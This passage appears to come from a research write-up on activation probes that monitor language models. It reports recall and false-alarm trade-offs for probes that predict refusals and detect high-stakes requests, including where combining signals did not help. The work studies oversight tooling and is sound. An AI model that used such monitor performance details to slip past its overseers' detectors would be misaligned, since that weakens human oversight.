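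This calculation assumes that scores follow bell curves even far out in the tails, where real scores may behave differently. Gao found that retraining a refusal-predicting probe to focus on low false-positive rates lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but improved its performance at a threshold meant for 10% false alarms. Recall there rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The same approach failed at a threshold meant for 5% false alarms, where recall dropped from 71.9% to 57.4%.

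The benefit of adding a signal also varies between tasks. Gao combined activations with information from the text and set thresholds to allow at most 5% false alarms. For detecting high-stakes requests, the combination caught 64% of cases, against 50% for activations alone. For predicting refusals, the combination and activations alone both caught 72%, so adding the text information did not improve recall, even though it required three forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter model. A team choosing between one probe and several therefore has to compare them at the false-alarm rate it can accept, measured on honest responses from the setting where it will use them.
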